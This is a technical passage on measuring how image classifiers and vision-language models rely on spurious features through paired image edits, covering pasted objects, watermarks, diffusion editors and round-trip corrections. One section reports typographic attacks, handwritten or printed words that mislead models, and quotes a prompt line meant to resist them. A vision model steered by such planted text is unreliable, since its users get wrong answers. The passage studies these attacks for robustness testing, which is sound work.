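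Without a bar, sensitivity was 87.0%, specificity 87.9% and AUC 0.953. None of the bars changed sensitivity significantly, but with only 23 melanomas a real change could easily have gone unnoticed. Four bars cut specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. At 0%, the network labelled all 107 moles as melanomas. Two bars also reduced the AUC significantly, the worse of them to 0.520, barely better than random ranking. At least two bars therefore sharply reduced specificity without significantly affecting the ranking, which fits the explanation given for the ink.

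The six scale bars differ in their effects, so a single average wouldn't describe any particular bar, and the right weights for it would depend on which manufacturers' bars occur in practice. Two of the bars had no significant effect on specificity, which suggests that an overlay alone isn't enough to disturb the network. Where imaging software prints the bar, a superimposed bar is close to the real feature because both are digital overlays. Ink is harder to imitate digitally because it sinks into the skin and follows its texture.

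### An elephant in the living room

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted whole objects into photographs to test object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph along its outline, pasted it into a picture of a living room and moved it around. In many positions the detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. In some positions the detector also no longer found a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, and in one it labelled a chair a couch.

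Because the elephant was a striking example, they also took 29 images and moved a pasted object across each in steps of five pixels. At each position, they matched the boxes for the original objects with those in the unedited image and averaged their overlap, counting a missing or extra box as zero. They called a position "affected" if this average fell below a threshold. The table shows the average percentage of affected positions at a loose and a very strict threshold.

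| Positions included | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 75.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% | 51.3% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% | 22.4% |

The first column is the better guide to errors that matter, because the strict threshold counts even slight shifts of a box. Most of those errors occurred where the pasted object covered part of something else. The 4.5% still matters, because a pasted object that touches nothing else should not change the label of, for example, a cup across the room.

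Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is that a detector mixes information from neighbouring parts of the picture. Their example is a partly hidden cat that a detector labelled a zebra. The label didn't change when they blanked everything outside the cat's box. It became "cat" when they also blanked the pixels inside the box that didn't belong to the cat, and "dog" when they then filled the area outside the box with random noise. This is one picture, but it shows that an object's label can depend on pixels that belong to other objects. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap with a more confident one. If the pasted object removes the more confident box, a discarded box can reappear, which may in turn affect boxes further away.

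The five detectors in the study date from 2018 or earlier, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to current detectors. The list of things that pasting changes is still useful, because those changes come from the edit and occur whichever model is tested.

### What pasting changes besides the feature

A pasted object hides part of the original photograph. If it hides the handle of a mug or the edge of a tumour, the score for the correct label may fall even if the model does not use the pasted object as a cue. Placing the object on empty background avoids this, but restricts the test to positions where the feature may seldom occur. But some features normally cover part of the scene. A surgical drape, for example, always covers skin, so an auditor who wants to measure the effect of drapes in practice should let the pasted drape cover skin too.

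Pasting also leaves hard edges. Rosenfeld and colleagues copied only the pixels inside an object's outline, which creates abrupt borders that the detectors' training photographs may not contain. This was not a problem for the COCO objects pasted into Miniplaces, because the training images had the same borders. When an object is pasted onto an ordinary photograph, a model may react to the border itself. Softening the border would reduce this problem but might not remove it.

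A model that uses context may also change its output because the combination or arrangement of objects is unusual. Elephants rarely stand in living rooms, and a large person rarely appears above a small bus, even though people and buses often appear together. To test this, Rosenfeld and colleagues copied an object from a picture into another part of the same picture, which added no new kind of object to the scene. The labels still changed. In one case, a cow's foot was labeled "remote" when it lay near a television. Unfamiliar combinations therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the copied objects still had hard borders and often still covered something, so the test doesn't separate the effects of borders and covering.

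### The sham edit

A sham edit matches the tested edit in size, position and method but leaves out the feature. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.62 for the correct label. The auditor pastes a patch containing the feature into a corner, and the score falls to 0.41. A neutral patch of the same size, pasted into the same corner of the original, gives a score of 0.55.

| Version | Score | Change from the original |
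|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | |
| Neutral patch | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Feature patch | 0.41 | −0.21 |

Patching itself therefore accounts for 0.07 of the 0.21 fall, and the feature accounts for the other 0.14. Without the sham edit, the auditor would have overstated the feature's effect by half. The split is nearly the same with logits instead of probabilities: patching accounts for 34% of the fall instead of 33%.

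The corrected effect is the difference between the two patched versions, 0.41 − 0.55 = −0.14. The original image's score cancels out and only shows how much patching itself changes the score. The correction can reverse the sign of the effect. If the feature patch had given 0.58 and the neutral patch 0.50, the uncorrected effect would be −0.04 and the corrected one +0.08. The feature would then raise the score, while the patch would lower it by hiding something the classifier uses.

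This correction assumes that the two patches do the same incidental damage. They cover the same pixels, but a grey square on a bright wall may have a sharper border than the feature patch, and may be unusual enough to affect the classifier's output itself. A control made by shuffling the feature patch's pixels keeps its colours but introduces a new texture. For a watermark, the auditor could use a meaningless string in the same font to measure the effect of the particular words, or a blank patch to measure the effect of having any text there at all. No patch is perfectly neutral, so it makes sense to try several and report how much the corrected effect varies between them.

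DeGrave and colleagues used a sham edit of this kind when they swapped random patches between X-rays. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) uses a looser control. Its images show birds pasted onto land and water scenes, some with a watermark, and its edits include "null edits" such as mirroring the picture, changing its colours slightly or cropping it. These show how strongly a network reacts to changes that shouldn't matter. But they don't cover the same pixels as a watermark or add the same borders, so an auditor couldn't subtract their effect in the same way.

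A sham edit controls less well for the oddness of a scene. A grey patch in a living room isn't odd in the way an elephant is, so subtracting the patch's effect leaves the effect of the oddness in the estimate. Pasting in a different large animal would be a better control if the auditor wants to know whether elephants in particular matter. An editor that redraws the whole picture needs a different control, the round-trip edit.

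### Watermarks

Watermarks avoid most of these problems. They are usually semi-transparent, so they hide little, and real watermarks are also overlaid on finished photographs. They also appear in training data. ImageNet contains pictures with Chinese watermarks, and researchers already knew that these affect the class "carton". *Mark My Words* (2023) reports that they affect many other classes and that every network in the study was sensitive to them. Leaving out the most watermark-sensitive parts of a network's internal representation before fine-tuning reduced its reliance on watermarks without a significant loss of performance.

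Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) introduced ImageNet-W, a test set based on ImageNet for measuring reliance on watermarks, in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. They found that vision models, including the large general-purpose models of the time, struggled when images contained several shortcuts at once, regardless of the models' training data, architecture or form of supervision. Methods designed to remove shortcuts also had trouble, because reducing reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on another.

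*SwordBench* (2026) adapts the ImageNet-W procedure to ten classes, using class names as watermarks. A picture might have the word "church" in transparent letters across an object that is not a church. In the training images, each watermark names the picture's true class, which makes a model more sensitive to watermarks. The later experiments use only the pairs of class and watermark in which the text significantly reduced accuracy, so they don't show how large such effects usually are. Goyal and colleagues' choice of bathroom and shower scenes had the same drawback.

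The pasted birds in *Peel, Don't Whack* show that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can still increase its reliance on another, the problem described in Li and colleagues' title. In the training images, the kind of bird correlated with both the background (0.95) and a "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark (0.90). A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on these images was 98.9% accurate on new images with the same correlations, but only 66.5% accurate on the worst-performing group. Applying the remedy only to the background lowered accuracy on the watermark group from 97.3% to 93.5%, and applying it only to the watermark lowered accuracy on the background group from 91.9% to 86.2%. An effect measured with image pairs therefore holds only for the weights tested, and after any retraining the auditor should measure the effect of every feature again, including those the retraining didn't address.

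The same experiment includes an edit that replaces the bird with one from the other class but keeps the old label. The detection method flagged this edit in its first round, along with the background and the watermark, but a bird classifier should respond when the bird changes. Someone therefore has to decide from the label's meaning whether a feature is spurious, because even a carefully measured large paired effect doesn't establish that.

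### Handwritten words and printed ones

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) compares misleading text inserted into a photograph with physical text in the same scene, which none of the studies described so far does. Nine people used their own phones to photograph everyday objects, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word or phrase handwritten on it. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 kinds of object and 206 different words or phrases.

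Each photograph exists in three versions:

- The original shows the handwritten word.
- In the clean version, the team painted over the note in its own colour, so the note is still there but blank.
- In the synthetic version, they put the same word back digitally, in a standard typeface (Roboto) and in the colour of the original ink.

The blank note serves as a neutral patch. A note covers the same part of the scene in all three versions, so comparing them isolates the effect of the writing from that of the note itself. However, painting over the note replaces real paper with flat colour, so the handwritten and blank versions also differ in texture. Only a photograph of a real blank note would remove that difference.

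Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 CLIP-type models (including SigLIP), which score how well a picture matches a piece of text, and 12 vision-language models, which answer questions in words. Each model had to choose between two labels, the object and the written word, such as "clock" and "taxi" for a clock with a note that reads "taxi". The table gives the accuracy of some of these models.

| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word | Printed word |
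|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50 (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B-32 (LAION-2B data) | 98.5% | 74.7% | 56.2% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Westerhoff and colleagues found that the accuracy of CLIP-type models fell by an average of about 26 percentage points with real handwriting and 36 with synthetic print. These averages don't support their conclusion that synthetic text is just as effective as real text. An auditor who had only the printed version would have overstated the effect of the handwriting by more than a third. No single correction factor would work, because the error varies between models. For the ViT-B-32 in the table, accuracy fell by 23.8 points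 with handwriting and 42.3 with print, while for some other CLIP models the two falls were nearly equal. Perhaps these models can read a clean typeface more easily than nine people's handwriting.

Because the versions are paired, one can also check whether the two kinds of text mislead a model on the same pictures. The next table gives the average number of pictures for the CLIP-type models that scored above 90% on the clean version and for the 12 models that answer in words.

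| Which text misled the model | CLIP-type models | Models that answer in words |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 341 | 201 |
| Printed only | 154 | 96 |
| Handwritten only | 18 | 124 |
| Neither | 648 | 741 |

In the first group, printed text misled the models on 95% of the pictures where handwriting did, and on many others. For these models, a test with printed text therefore finds most of the pictures that are vulnerable to handwriting, but it overestimates how often real handwriting would succeed.

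The models that answer in words show almost the opposite pattern. Across all 12, the average fall is about 27 points with handwriting and 24 with print. But print misled them on only 62% of the pictures where handwriting did. The averages are close because the pictures where only handwriting misled a model are nearly balanced by those where only print did. If the models sampled their answers at random, some of this disagreement is noise, and repeated runs would show how much. On these results, printed text is a reasonable substitute for handwriting when estimating the average effect on these models, but it predicts poorly which pictures they will get wrong.

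Even the average can be misleading for a single model. Handwriting lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by 47.1 points, and print lowered it by 34.3. For GPT-4o, handwriting lowered the score by 2.7 points and print by 4.9, a difference of only 2.2 points, but nearly twice the effect.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were much harder to mislead than most of the other models, though both now have successors, which these figures don't cover. The LLaVA results show that robustness depends on more than the image encoder. All the LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, which lost 65 points to handwriting when used alone, yet the largest LLaVA lost only 14. Adding the instruction "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the prompt made little difference.

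Some of the weakest models lost no accuracy when handwriting was added, but that is no reason to prefer them. One small ViT-B-32 was right on 89.2% of the clean pictures and 90.8% of those with handwriting, presumably because it had never learned to read.

Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture, but the note's size may not be the cause. The large and small notes appear in different photographs, and a picture with a large note may also be a close-up or show a smaller object. Measuring the effect of size would require enlarging the note, or the word on it, within the same photograph.

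## Twins made by generative image editors

Pasting and overpainting work for features that sit on top of a photograph, such as a watermark or the writing on a note. They can't make a face older, turn a sunny street into a rainy one or darken a dog's fur, because these features run through the whole object or scene. Removal is difficult too. Cutting a pacemaker out of a chest X-ray leaves a hole that must be filled with the tissue the device was hiding. A generative editor can make all of these changes by redrawing part or all of the picture, but the auditor no longer decides exactly which pixels change.

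### How a diffusion editor makes a twin

Most recent editors are diffusion models, which are networks trained to remove noise from images. A typical edit has five steps:

1. The editor mixes the image with random noise, x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε, where x is the image, ε is the noise and a sets how much of the image survives. Many editors first encode the image as a smaller array of numbers and add the noise to that.
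2. It removes the noise in small steps, and at each step something steers the result towards the wanted feature.
3. A mask may limit the change to one region. Outside the mask, the editor puts the original content back.
4. If the editor worked on an encoded version, it decodes the result into pixels.
5. The auditor checks that the feature changed and that the rest of the picture did not.

With too little noise, the pacemaker survives the edit. With too much, the patient's ribs may change as well.

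An auditor can steer the edit with a written instruction. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the instruction (e_text) and once without it (e_none), and the editor uses

e = e_none + s · (e_text − e_none)

A larger s, called the guidance scale, pushes the picture further towards the instruction.

*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2024) steers the editor with a classifier instead. This classifier recognises the feature, for example a pacemaker, and is separate from the one under audit. At each step the editor estimates the finished image, calculates which changes would lower the pacemaker score, and moves the picture in that direction. A penalty keeps the picture close to the original. The editor creates the mask automatically by comparing its current estimate with the original, and restores every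 region where the two hardly differ. It starts masking halfway through, because the early estimates are blurred.

Editing speed matters because measuring an average effect precisely requires hundreds of image pairs. An older method took over 12 hours to edit 1,000 small face images, while the newer method took 46 minutes on the same kind of graphics card.

### Pacemakers, chest drains, rulers and smiles

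To test whether such edits measure reliance correctly, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers that should rely on a feature to different degrees. In one training set, every patient with an enlarged heart had a pacemaker and no other patient did. In a second, 75% of patients with an enlarged heart had one, as did 25% of the others. In a third, half of each group had one, so the pacemaker carried no information about the heart. They did the same for chest drains and collapsed lungs, rulers and malignant skin lesions, and smiles and age. They then edited every image in a balanced test set, removing the feature where it was present and adding it where it was absent.

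The table gives the results for the ResNet-18 classifiers. Each of the two effects is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. The last column gives the average size of the change, regardless of direction.

| Label and feature | Share with the feature, by class | Effect from removing it | Effect from adding it | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% / 0% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
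| | 75% / 25% | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| | 50% / 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% / 0% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| | 75% / 25% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| | 50% / 50% | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Malignant lesion, ruler | 100% / 0% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| | 75% / 25% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| | 50% / 50% | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Age, smile | 100% / 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| | 75% / 25% | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
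| | 50% / 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.14 |

The effects grow with the strength of the link in the training data, as expected if the edits work. The mean absolute difference, in the last column, is a poorer guide to reliance. It is still 0.12 for the balanced classifier, which had no reason to use pacemakers, and only 0.15 for the classifier trained on the 75/25 set. Random side effects of editing cancel in an average of signed differences but not in an average of absolute ones. The same pattern might also arise if the balanced classifier responds to pacemakers in opposite ways on different patients. Only a control edit that leaves the pacemaker unchanged could distinguish the two explanations.

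Adding a feature and removing it don't always change the score by the same amount. With the strongest link, adding a chest drain raised the score by 0.22, but removing one lowered it by only 0.04. The editor may have left traces of the drain behind, or the classifier may respond to something else in those X-rays that accompanies a drain, and the average doesn't show which.

In the last row, smiles appear to raise the score by 0.09 when the editor removes them but to lower it by 0.04 when the editor adds them. A constant shift from editing, like the one considered for the autoencoder twins, would explain the contradiction. If smiling raises the score by 0.025 on every face and editing alone lowers it by 0.065, removing a smile gives an estimate of 0.09 and adding one gives −0.04. Averaging the two estimates cancels the shift, provided that smiling has the same effect in both groups of faces.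 An auditor who only removed smiles would have overstated the effect more than threefold.

### Changing a feature by degrees

Comparing two versions of an image can miss a response that rises and then falls. A classifier that estimates age may raise its estimate as brown hair turns gray, then lower it as the hair becomes platinum blond, a color many young people choose. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use this hypothetical case to argue for gradual edits. They raise the guidance scale in small steps to produce pictures with more and more of the feature, and record the classifier's output on each. Their score is the average size of the change in output per step.

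The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* shows that with only two versions of an image, the score is the absolute difference between the model's outputs. This is close to the Causal Concept Effect for a single image, but without the sign, so opposite effects on different images don't cancel when the auditor averages the scores.

One test of the method used three small networks that classify pictures as cats or dogs. One was trained on ordinary photographs, one only on dark cats and light dogs, and one only on light cats and dark dogs. The network trained on dark cats and light dogs correctly classified 93.9% of new pictures with that pairing, but only 45.8% of pictures of light cats and dark dogs. When a generative image editor gradually darkened the fur of a light-coloured dog, both biased networks' predictions changed, while the unbiased network's prediction remained "dog".

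The scores for that picture were 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one, a much smaller difference than the answers suggest. This may be because the score counts movement in either direction. An output that rises from 0.05 to 0.50 and falls back has the same total movement as one that rises from 0.05 to 0.95, although only the latter crosses the threshold. The scores separated the networks better when Penzel and Denzler lightened all the dark cats in the test set, with 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one. A plot of the output against the strength of the edit is more informative than the score alone.

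Noise can also produce a high score, so the method includes a significance test that shuffles the outputs into random order 10,000 times and recalculates the score each time. If the output changes smoothly along the series, shuffling puts very different values next to each other, so the original score is unusually low compared with the shuffled ones. A regular zigzag would make the original score unusually high, and the test can detect both patterns.

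The test shows that the output depends on the position in the series, but not that the fur is the reason. Neighbouring pictures in the series are nearly identical, so almost any gradual change, including one the auditor didn't intend, will produce a smooth response. When the editor darkened the background of the dog picture, the test was significant for all three networks, even at a score of 0.00006. The size of the score is better evidence than its significance. On the same picture, changing the fur had at least ten times the effect of changing the background, so gradual editing alone can't account for the response to fur.

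Failed edits pull the average in the other direction. The supplement shows background edits that failed at every setting tried. It also reports that fur scores were generally higher for ten images whose edits had passed a check by eye than for the whole test set, as expected if failed edits lower the average.

Penzel and Denzler also used their score to predict whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the biased networks, its predictions were correct 84% and 82% of the time, while the best of six methods that highlight important image regions reached 68% and 67%. This comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the network's outputs during the same edit whose result it predicts. The other methods' predictions were based on changes in a heat map.

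A feature can also be varied gradually without an editor. The same researchers photographed a toy elephant, a giraffe and a stegosaurus on a turntable and measured how well CLIP matched each view to the animal's name. The match was best from the side and worst from the front or back. Turning a real object avoids editing artefacts, but few features can be varied this way.

### Finding the feature before testing it

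A paired test normally needs someone to suspect a feature first. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, combined an automatic search for features with a paired test of each candidate, in four stages:

1. A counterfactual explainer changes images until the classifier's answer flips.
2. A vision-language model describes in words what changed in each pair.
3. A language model reads all the descriptions and proposes general explanations, such as "red object".
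4. An image editor adds or removes each proposed feature in other images, and the framework measures how often the answer changes.

The last stage is needed because a single flipped image is ambiguous. If a red metal ball turns brown and the answer changes, the classifier may be responding to red objects, red metal objects, brown objects or brown metal objects.

They tried the framework on 12 classifiers trained to detect a simple property, such as "cyan object", in CLEVR, a collection of computer-rendered scenes with coloured shapes. The true rule ranked first in 11 cases. In the other case, the language model had proposed only "red object" and "metal object", which had effects of 42.9% and 11.6%. When the researchers combined them by hand into the true rule, "red metal object", the effect rose to 61.6%.

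The measured effects ranked the candidate rules well but understated how much the classifiers relied on the true ones. A classifier that follows its rule exactly should change its answer after every successful edit, which would give an effect of 100%. The measured effects of the 11 true rules ranged from 24.2% for "metal object" to 71.7% for "yellow rubber object". Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes by the classifiers, but failed edits probably account for much of it. For example, a scene can contain several metal objects, and removing only one leaves the answer unchanged.

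Zablocki and colleagues examined a classifier that labels faces in the CelebA portraits "old" or "young". They first measured how much information each feature shares with the classifier's answer in unedited pictures, on a scale from 0 to 100%. This observational audit gives a different ranking of the features than the edits do.

| Feature | Association in unedited pictures | Effect of editing |
|---|---|---|
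| Receding hairline | 29.9% | 2.0% |
| Neck wrinkles | 28.1% | 3.0% |
| Wrinkles on the forehead | 26.4% | 6.5% |
| Wrinkles around the eyes | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Glasses | 16.5% | 11.5% |
| Drooping eyelids | 15.4% | 2.5% |

Confounding is the obvious explanation for the hairline result. A man with a receding hairline usually has other signs of age, and these remain when the editor fills in his hair. Glasses have the largest effect but one of the weaker associations. However, glasses are easy to draw, while an editor may change a hairline too little to matter, so part of the difference between the two effects may reflect how well each edit worked.

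The 11.5% for glasses is a net figure. The classifier labeled the face "old" with glasses and "young" without them in 16.0% of the pairs, and the reverse in 4.5%, so the flip rate was 20.5%. Some of the reverse flips may be genuine, since glasses could make a few faces look younger to the classifier, and others may come from unintended changes to the image.

Features can also interact. Changing the hairline and the glasses together had an effect of 24.6%, while their separate effects add up to 13.5%. An audit that tests features one at a time can miss such interactions.

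In the hardest test, a classifier for driving scenes had learned from deliberately biased data to answer "cannot turn right" when there were vehicles in the left lane. People who had studied the classifier's answers earlier had missed the bias, and a language model that wasn't given the flipped images didn't include it in its lists of possible causes. GIFT proposed "dense traffic in left lane" and measured an effect of 45%. The broader "dense traffic" had an effect of 51%, but adding dense traffic usually puts cars in the left lane too, so the two figures partly measure the same thing.

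To save time, the framework edits only for features whose association reaches 15%. This brings back the weakness of observational audits. The mix of cases can hide a real effect, as it did with the hospital tag, and the framework would never edit for a feature hidden in this way.

### Swapping objects to test vision-language models

The same kind of edit can test models that answer questions about pictures. These models sometimes report objects that aren't there (hallucination) or overlook objects that are. Xu and colleagues suspected that the models rely on which objects usually appear together. In their example, a model overlooks skis under a bear's paw because there is no person in the picture.

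The researchers replaced one object in a picture and kept another. Gemini, a vision-language model from Google, picked the substitute from a list of objects that seldom appear with the kept object, and wrote a description of the new scene. A segmentation model outlined the old object, and the researchers enlarged the outline so that its shape wouldn't influence the result. A diffusion model then filled the area with the new object, and the researchers discarded poor results by hand.

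They define two quantities, with Y = 1 for a right answer and Q for the question:

Average causal effect = E[Y | do(X = X_edited), Q] − E[Y | X, Q]

Direct causal strength = E[Y | do(X = X_edited), Q]

The average causal effect is the change in accuracy from the original picture to the edited one. It is reported as a drop for questions about the object kept in the picture, and as a rise for questions about absent objects that often appear with the removed one. Direct causal strength is the accuracy on the edited picture alone. It is used for questions about the new object and reported as the share of wrong answers.

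| Model | Drop for the kept object (points) | Rise for absent objects (points) | New object missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 5.4 | 10.2 | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 2.8 | 7.1 | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.8 | 0.5 | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 1.5 | 12.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8.1 | 0.3 | 21.4% |

Only the average causal effect compares two versions of a picture. Direct causal strength has no baseline, so a badly drawn object lowers it just as an unexpected one does. Xu and colleagues checked the drawings by using CLIP to score how well the redrawn region matched the names of the old and new objects. The score for the new object rose from 20.6 to 27.5, and the score for the old one fell from 26.5 to 22.4. So the new objects are recognisable on average, but this check covers only the redrawn region.

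The changes in accuracy could come from reliance on familiar combinations, or from models answering "no" more often when part of a picture looks artificial. The right answer is "yes" for the kept object and "no" for the absent ones, so answering "no" more often would lower accuracy on the first kind of question and raise it on the second, as happened with all nine models in the study. An auditor could test this with a sham edit, using the same editor to replace the object with another of its kind, such as one dog with another dog, and asking the same questions. Any drop that remained would come from the editing.

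Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to spurious correlations, citing Qwen2.5-VL. That model missed many of the new objects but had the smallest drop for the kept object, so whether the claim holds depends on the measure. The commercial models in the study have since had several successors, and the figures shouldn't be applied to those.

### When the editor is confounded

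An editor learns from training pictures that contain correlations of their own. If most of the old people in those pictures are men and most of the young people are women, an editor that makes a woman look older may also make her look like a man. *Counterfactual Image Editing* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) shows edits of this kind. In such a twin pair, the paired effect of age would include the effect of gender, so the pair would reproduce the confounding it was supposed to remove.

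Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, describe the same problem with hair. In CelebA, blond hair goes together with being female and wearing heavy makeup. An editor that moves a picture in the direction that most increases a "blond" score may therefore change the hair and the gender at once. Their remedy is to split an image's internal representation into many separate directions, change one of them, and then generate the picture:

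z′ = z + δ · v

Here z is the representation, v is one direction and δ is the size of the change.

They applied the method to a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars and is built on DINOv3, a large vision model. For each direction, they counted the edits that demonstrably changed the intended component and flipped the classifier's answer. A direction labelled "tracks" had 40 such edits, but the before-and-after pictures showed that it stood for a central view down a receding track, not for rails in general. An auditor who trusted the label would have reported the effect of a camera position as the effect of rails. The count also isn't an average effect, because it includes only successful flips.

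Weng and colleagues warn that their editor might change the disease along with the pacemaker. To prevent this, they trained the steering classifier only on patients with the disease, so that it couldn't use signs of disease to recognise pacemakers, and they limited the edits with masks. A mask helps with a pacemaker, which occupies a small area, but not with age. It also can't prevent unwanted changes inside the masked area. When Weng and colleagues edited smiles in CelebA, about three labelled facial attributes changed per picture, according to a separate classifier. Some of these, such as an open mouth, may be part of the smile, but others may not.

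### Checking the edited image

Researchers who build counterfactual image models use three general checks:

- Composition: if the auditor asks for no change, the editor should return the same picture.
- Effectiveness: if the auditor asks for a feature, a separate classifier should find it in the result.
- Reversibility: if the auditor changes a feature and then changes it back, the original picture should return.

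Composition checks for damage from encoding and decoding, effectiveness for edits that did nothing, and reversibility for information lost in making and undoing an edit. An auditor can also compare the classifier's score on the original picture with its score after the edit is undone, to see whether the loss affects the classifier.

A confounded editor can pass all three tests. Suppose it turns a dark-haired man into a blonde woman and, on request, back into the same man. The hair is blond when it should be, the original comes back, and the editor would still return the picture unchanged if asked for no change. The auditor therefore also has to check that features such as gender and makeup stayed the same, using a separate classifier. This works only for features that somebody thought of. The classifier should also be trained on different data, because one trained on the same pictures may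 itself use gender to recognise blond hair.

### What the data can determine

Better training on the same images wouldn't fully solve the problem. Pan and Bareinboim prove that a collection of labelled images almost never determines how an image would have looked if one of its features had been different. Many models of how the images were produced fit the collection equally well but predict different edited images. They prove this holds even when the auditor knows which labelled features affect which others.

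Their example is an edit that makes a young man without gray hair look old. In the data, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have gray hair. In one model that fits these figures, hair colour in old age is independent of hair colour in youth, so he goes gray with probability 0.40. In another, everyone who is gray when young stays gray. They make up 20 of the 40 percentage points, so the other 20 must come from the 80% who weren't gray, and his probability of going gray is 20/80 = 0.25. In a third, a hidden factor accounts for both age and hair colour, and ageing itself has no effect on hair, so his hair colour doesn't change.

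If we know that age affects hair colour and that no hidden factor affects both, we can rule out the third model but not the other two. The probability could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.50. Features without labels are even harder to handle. Pan and Bareinboim describe one model in which ageing doesn't change whether a person smiles, and another in which it removes every smile and adds one to every serious face. If half of people smile at every age, both models produce the same collection of photographs.

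Estimating an average effect over everyone requires less than this, and the average may be reliable even when the individual pairs aren't. In both of the remaining hair models, 40% of all people would have gray hair if everyone were old. The models differ in which people those are, and so in their results for any single twin pair or any group chosen by its present hair colour, such as young men who aren't gray.

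The proof is also limited to what an auditor can infer from the images, their labels and a causal diagram. An auditor who knows the process that produced the images can infer more. A watermark is laid over a finished photograph, so the version without it is the original photograph. A simulator likewise draws both versions by known rules. The result applies fully to age, weather or disease, where the editor has to infer the process from examples.

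As a practical compromise, Pan and Bareinboim ask the user to name the features that matter, called the care set. Their method aims to keep the behaviour of these features within the range that the data and the diagram allow, and lets everything else vary. This is a problem for an audit because the classifier may respond to something outside the care set, such as the background or the smile.

Sometimes the auditor also has to decide what the feature includes. If gray hair counts as part of aging, the edit should turn the hair gray, and the paired effect of age should include that change. It is also valid to leave the hair unchanged, to test whether the classifier responds to wrinkles and facial shape alone.

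### The round-trip edit

Even an editor that changes only the intended feature may leave a general trace on every picture it edits, such as smoother skin or less noise, which the original lacks. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed a correction for the same problem in text. They studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training, and used GPT-4o to rewrite texts with one attribute changed. GPT-4o also fixed typos without being asked to. They therefore rewrote each text twice, first changing the attribute and then changing it back, and compared the two rewritten versions.

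For an image that has the feature, the round-trip effect is

f(feature removed, then restored) − f(feature removed)

For an image without the feature, the editor adds it and then removes it, and the effect is f(feature added) − f(feature added, then removed). The comparison excludes the original image, whether or not that image had the feature.

Suppose a model gives an original image with the feature a score of 0.70. The score falls to 0.50 after the editor removes the feature and rises to 0.62 after the editor puts it back. The naive effect is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and the round-trip effect is 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12. The restored image should match the original, so the 0.08 difference in their scores shows that something went wrong in the editing. The true effect depends on what went wrong, which the scores alone don't show.

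| Why the restored picture scores 0.08 less | True effect |
|---|---|
| The first edit leaves a trace worth −0.08, and the second adds nothing to it | 0.12 |
| Each edit lowers the score by 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The edits leave no trace, but the editor restored the feature incompletely | 0.20 |

In the first case, both edited versions carry the same trace, so subtracting one score from the other cancels its effect. Fixing typos works like this, because a text without typos has none left to fix. In the second case, the removed version scores 0.70 − 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.50 and the restored one 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. The naive effect is 0.04 too high and the round-trip effect is 0.04 too low, so the correction doesn't reduce the size of the error. Images may behave like this, since each round of encoding and decoding can lose more detail. In the third case, the naive effect is right and the correction makes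 it worse. An effectiveness check on the restored picture would help detect this.

Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The unintended changes must come from the same distribution whichever way the editor changes the attribute. They must also add to the score independently of the attribute and of everything else in the text. The method might still work in some cases where these assumptions fail.

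Both assumptions are doubtful for images. Removing a pacemaker may leave a smooth patch of invented tissue, but redrawing the pacemaker covers that patch, so only one of the two edited versions shows the artefact. A confounded editor, such as one that changes gender whenever it changes hair colour, breaks the first assumption completely, because the two edited versions still differ in both and the round-trip effect still includes the effect of gender. The second assumption can fail because effects on a classifier's answers aren't always additive. In GIFT, the combined effect of glasses and hairline was much larger than the sum of their separate effects. Effects on logits may be closer to additive than effects on probabilities, but this isn't guaranteed.

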